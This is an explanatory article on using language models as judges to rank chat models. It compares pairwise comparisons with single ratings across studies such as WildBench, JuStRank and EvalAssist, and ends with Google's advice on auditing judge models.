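The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a judge that labelled items at random started to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1, because random labels can't make nearly random labels much worse. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their pairwise preference datasets have a lower alpha (0.12 for generated images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for speech), so a judge that passed on them might be no better than chance at assessing quality.

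## Leaderboards and the choices of practitioners

Developers mostly use judge models to find out which chat model is better. A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank the models correctly, as long as its errors don't favour one of them.

### How averaging produces a ranking

Suppose chat model X gives the better answer to 60% of prompts and chat model Y to the other 40%. A judge picks the better answer 65% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The share of prompts on which it favours X is

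$$0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.35 = 0.53.$$

That lead is small, but the judge becomes more likely to rank X first as the number of prompts grows. The probability is about 73% with 100 prompts, 91% with 500 and 99.6% with 2,000.

Another judge is also right 65% of the time, but it favours Y's style. It picks the better answer 55% of the time when X wrote it and 80% when Y did. This judge favours X on only $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.41$ of prompts, so it ranks Y first, and adding prompts only makes this wrong ranking more certain. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, therefore argue that accuracy on single answers can't show how well a judge ranks chat models. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* proposes estimating each judge's reliability along with the models' strengths. But this method uses only the judges'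 comparisons, so it would probably count a bias that all the judges share as quality.

Among the judges that Han and Kim tested in 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30 with voters on single answers. Yet on 22 of the 23 pairs of chat models where one model won at least 60% of the human votes, a random sample of 25 verdicts from either judge favored that model at least 95% of the time. On eight of these pairs, reaching that rate with human votes took samples of 50 or more, because individual voters are noisy.

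Even with samples of up to 100 verdicts, Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach that reliability on 8 of the 23 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 6 and GPT-6 Luna on 16. Each of these judges favoured some developers' models more than voters did. For example, voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 put it fourth. Bias toward a judge's own developer doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Haiku scored Anthropic's models lower than voters did and OpenAI's Luna scored Anthropic's models much higher. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have hurt its results.

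### WildBench, with both formats on the same tasks

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied both pairwise comparison and single ratings to 1,024 difficult requests from real users. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge for both and had a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each request.

For the comparison score, the judge compared each answer with those of three baseline models (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B). An answer earned 1 point if it was much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and -0.5 or -1 if it was worse. For the rating score, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues averaged the scores for each chat model and correlated the averages with the ratings that Chatbot Arena had calculated from human votes by May 2024.

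| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Comparing | Rating | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, 14 chat models | 0.973 | 0.940 | 0.554 |
| Pearson, top six | 0.984 | 0.955 | 0.472 |
| Spearman, 14 chat models | 0.978 | 0.943 | 0.376 |
| Kendall, 14 chat models | 0.912 | 0.846 | – |

Comparisons do only slightly better than ratings on every measure. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and the Kendall correlations imply that comparisons put 4 of these pairs in the wrong order, while ratings put 7 in the wrong order.

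The result for the top six depends on which model is sixth. Llama 3 8B is sixth with an Arena rating of 1144, one point ahead of Qwen1.5 72B. If Qwen1.5 72B replaces it, the published scores give a correlation of 0.90 for comparisons and 0.91 for ratings, which puts ratings ahead instead of comparisons.

Both correlations are also high partly because the 14 models differ so much in quality. Their Arena ratings run from 980 for Gemma 2B to 1251 for GPT-4 Turbo, and the Elo formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 83% of the votes between those two. Almost any judge can tell two such models apart. Even average answer length, which requires no judge, has a correlation of 0.55 with the human votes.

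Using Arena's ratings as the target may also favour pairwise comparison. The ratings summarise how often voters prefer a model's answer to another shown beside it, and a judge that compares answers estimates nearly the same thing. If seeing two answers together makes both voters and the judge give more weight to length or formatting, the judge's results will correlate more strongly with Arena's ratings.

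The comparison score used three judgements per answer, while the rating score used one. Lin and colleagues estimate that rating a model costs about $5 and that comparing it costs three to four times as much.

### Rankings from an equal number of judgements

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* separates the effect of the format from that of the number of judgements. The judges rated or compared answers from 18 chat models to prompts from AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard. The table shows Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena. It includes the ratings both as plain averages and as preferences derived from them. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to combine these preferences, as they did for the direct comparisons.

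| Judge (2024) and prompts | Ratings, averaged | Ratings, derived preferences | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard | 0.963 | 0.940 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard | 0.946 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Arena-Hard | 0.686 | 0.721 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.849 | 0.861 | 0.911 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AlpacaEval | 0.560 | 0.884 | 0.901 |

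Comparing every pair in both orders, as in this table, takes 306 judgements per prompt, while rating takes 18. When the researchers used the same number of judgements for both formats, ratings did slightly better with strong judges, but comparisons stayed clearly ahead with several weaker ones. They also found that a fixed number of comparisons gives better results when spread thinly over many prompts than when concentrated on a few.

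Some of the weakness of ratings came from averaging them. On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama's correlation rose from 0.560 to 0.884 when its existing ratings were converted into derived preferences. The researchers explain that such judges give most answers very similar scores, and that derived preferences keep the small differences between answers to the same prompt. Averages can also be sensitive to a few extreme scores. If one model gets 9, 9, 9 and 1 on four prompts and another gets 8 every time, the first has the lower average (7 against 8) but wins three of the four prompts.

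Neither format ranks similar models well. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval prompts, the Kendall correlation was about 25 points lower for pairs of models whose Arena ratings were roughly 40 points apart. With a gap of that size, the better model wins only 56% of the votes. Developers often compare models this close, such as two versions of the same model.

### JuStRank, where ratings came out ahead

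Gera and colleagues used eight reward models and ten general language models as judges to rank 63 chat models on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard. Each language model judged answers in four ways: with a score from 0 to 100, with a verbal scale from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", with the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was good, and by comparing each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

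The method of asking for judgments affected the quality of the rankings nearly as much as the choice of judge. Judges usually ranked the models better with one of the two rating scales than with comparisons, though GPT-4o was a notable exception. Qwen2.5 72B with the verbal scale had the best result, a Kendall correlation of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o reached 0.82 with comparisons, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters also reached 0.82.

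This contradicts the common advice to use comparisons, even though the target was itself built from comparisons. But Gera and colleagues tested only one kind of comparison, with a single opponent and five possible verdicts, ranging from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. If two good chat models both beat an old opponent nearly every time, the comparison hardly separates them. The five verdicts may also have hurt the results. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, comparisons with five possible verdicts nearly always did worse than a plain choice between two answers, especially with open models. Using a single opponent made strong judges only slightly worse.

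The direct system-level evidence on the two formats comes from 2024 judges and shows no general advantage for either. Han and Kim used current judges, but only for pairwise comparisons.

### Formats in current evaluations

Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, still collects pairwise votes. Wins and draws both change the two models' ratings, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes. Pairwise comparison suits a public site because voters need no training and each voter's leniency cancels out.

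By October 2026 Arena users were also voting on whole websites that two anonymous models had built for them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often judge models picked the same website as the voter in 6,858 of these votes, excluding ties. Gemini 3 Flash matched the voter 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code and 69.1% when it also saw a record of another model clicking through the site. Missing information can therefore limit a judge's agreement with people, whether it compares answers in pairs or rates them singly.

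To find out whether computer games worked, Chi and colleagues relied on a judge model instead of votes. The judge decided whether each requirement, such as the player being able to stand on a platform, was working or broken. It was right 77.0% of the time when it inspected the code and 81.6% when it could use interaction. They point out that a program can look better than its rival but be broken, or meet every requirement but be unpleasant to use.

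Two benchmarks that OpenAI released in 2025 show the same division. GDPval covers work products such as reports, slides and spreadsheets. Professionals in the relevant occupation compare a model's product with one by an experienced peer, without knowing which is which. The human product gives the comparison a fixed reference point, so a win is stronger evidence of quality than a win over another weak model.

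HealthBench instead scores each answer on its own. Physicians wrote a checklist for every conversation, with points for good features and deductions for harmful ones, and a judge model decides which criteria the answer meets. A health answer can be better than its rival and still fail to tell someone to go to hospital, and only an absolute criterion catches that. But the score depends on the checklist, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* showed how poorly a checklist can distinguish good answers from mediocre ones.

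### What fifteen practitioners preferred

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, asked fifteen engineers, data scientists and researchers who evaluate models at IBM which format they preferred. Participants wrote criteria for a judge model and refined them until satisfied. Each worked on three tasks in both formats: choosing good summaries, checking whether a chatbot's answers stuck to a company document, and judging how inclusive an invitation to an office party was.

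Seven preferred single ratings, four preferred comparisons, and four said it depended on the task. If the eleven who chose a side had tossed coins, a split at least this uneven would have come up about 55% of the time, so the count says little about practitioners in general. Their reasons are more useful:

- Those who preferred ratings felt that they had more control and could see what was wrong with each answer. One pointed out that a comparison puts even a set of bad answers in order.
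- Those who preferred comparisons found the criteria easier to write, because it is hard to define in advance what makes a summary a 3 or a 4.
- One of those who said it depended would use ratings to check compliance and comparisons to find the single best answer.

The participants chose a format mainly to suit the decision they had to make, so their preference is not evidence that ratings agree better with people. Ashktorab and colleagues also measured how often participants agreed with the judge, but the only difference they report is a marginal one between tasks. The measure is also flawed because some participants changed their own verdicts after reading the judge's explanation. Explanations were easier to find in the rating format, which may be why participants considered them more helpful there.

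A format's popularity among developers is no better as evidence that it agrees with human annotators. Developers may choose ratings because they are cheap, or comparisons because earlier papers used them. Once a judge is established, its own scores can also seem to confirm that it works. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with BM25, an old method of ranking documents by keywords. If researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 that BM25 returns, BM25 gets a perfect score. Similarly, a chat model tuned to score well with a judge will rise on that judge's leaderboard. More developers may then adopt the judge because the leaderboard seems to show progress, even though nobody has checked whether people like the answers.

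### Google's advice on auditing a judge

Most of Google's October 2026 guidance on checking a judge model applies to both pairwise comparison and single ratings. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google tells developers to have the judge score the same output several times and to suspect an ambiguous rubric if the scores vary widely. Google then tells them to compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most answers are acceptable.

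Google also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models to judge each output. It suggests that disagreement between the models can show, without immediate human review, that an evaluation is getting worse.

Han and Kim's results support that suggestion only in part. GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 of 23 pairs of chat models and was right on 7 of those. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku 4.5 shared, 7 out of 8 were right, but 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong. A second judge can therefore help identify an unreliable one, but agreement between two judges doesn't prove that their conclusion is right.

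Human labels have a limit too, because a developer can fit the judge's prompt too closely to them. In Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, Google advises developers to refine the prompt until the judge's verdicts match people's, and then to test it on new inputs. Many participants in EvalAssist made their criteria more and more specific until the judge agreed with them, but the resulting criteria worked for the summaries of one article and not for those of another.
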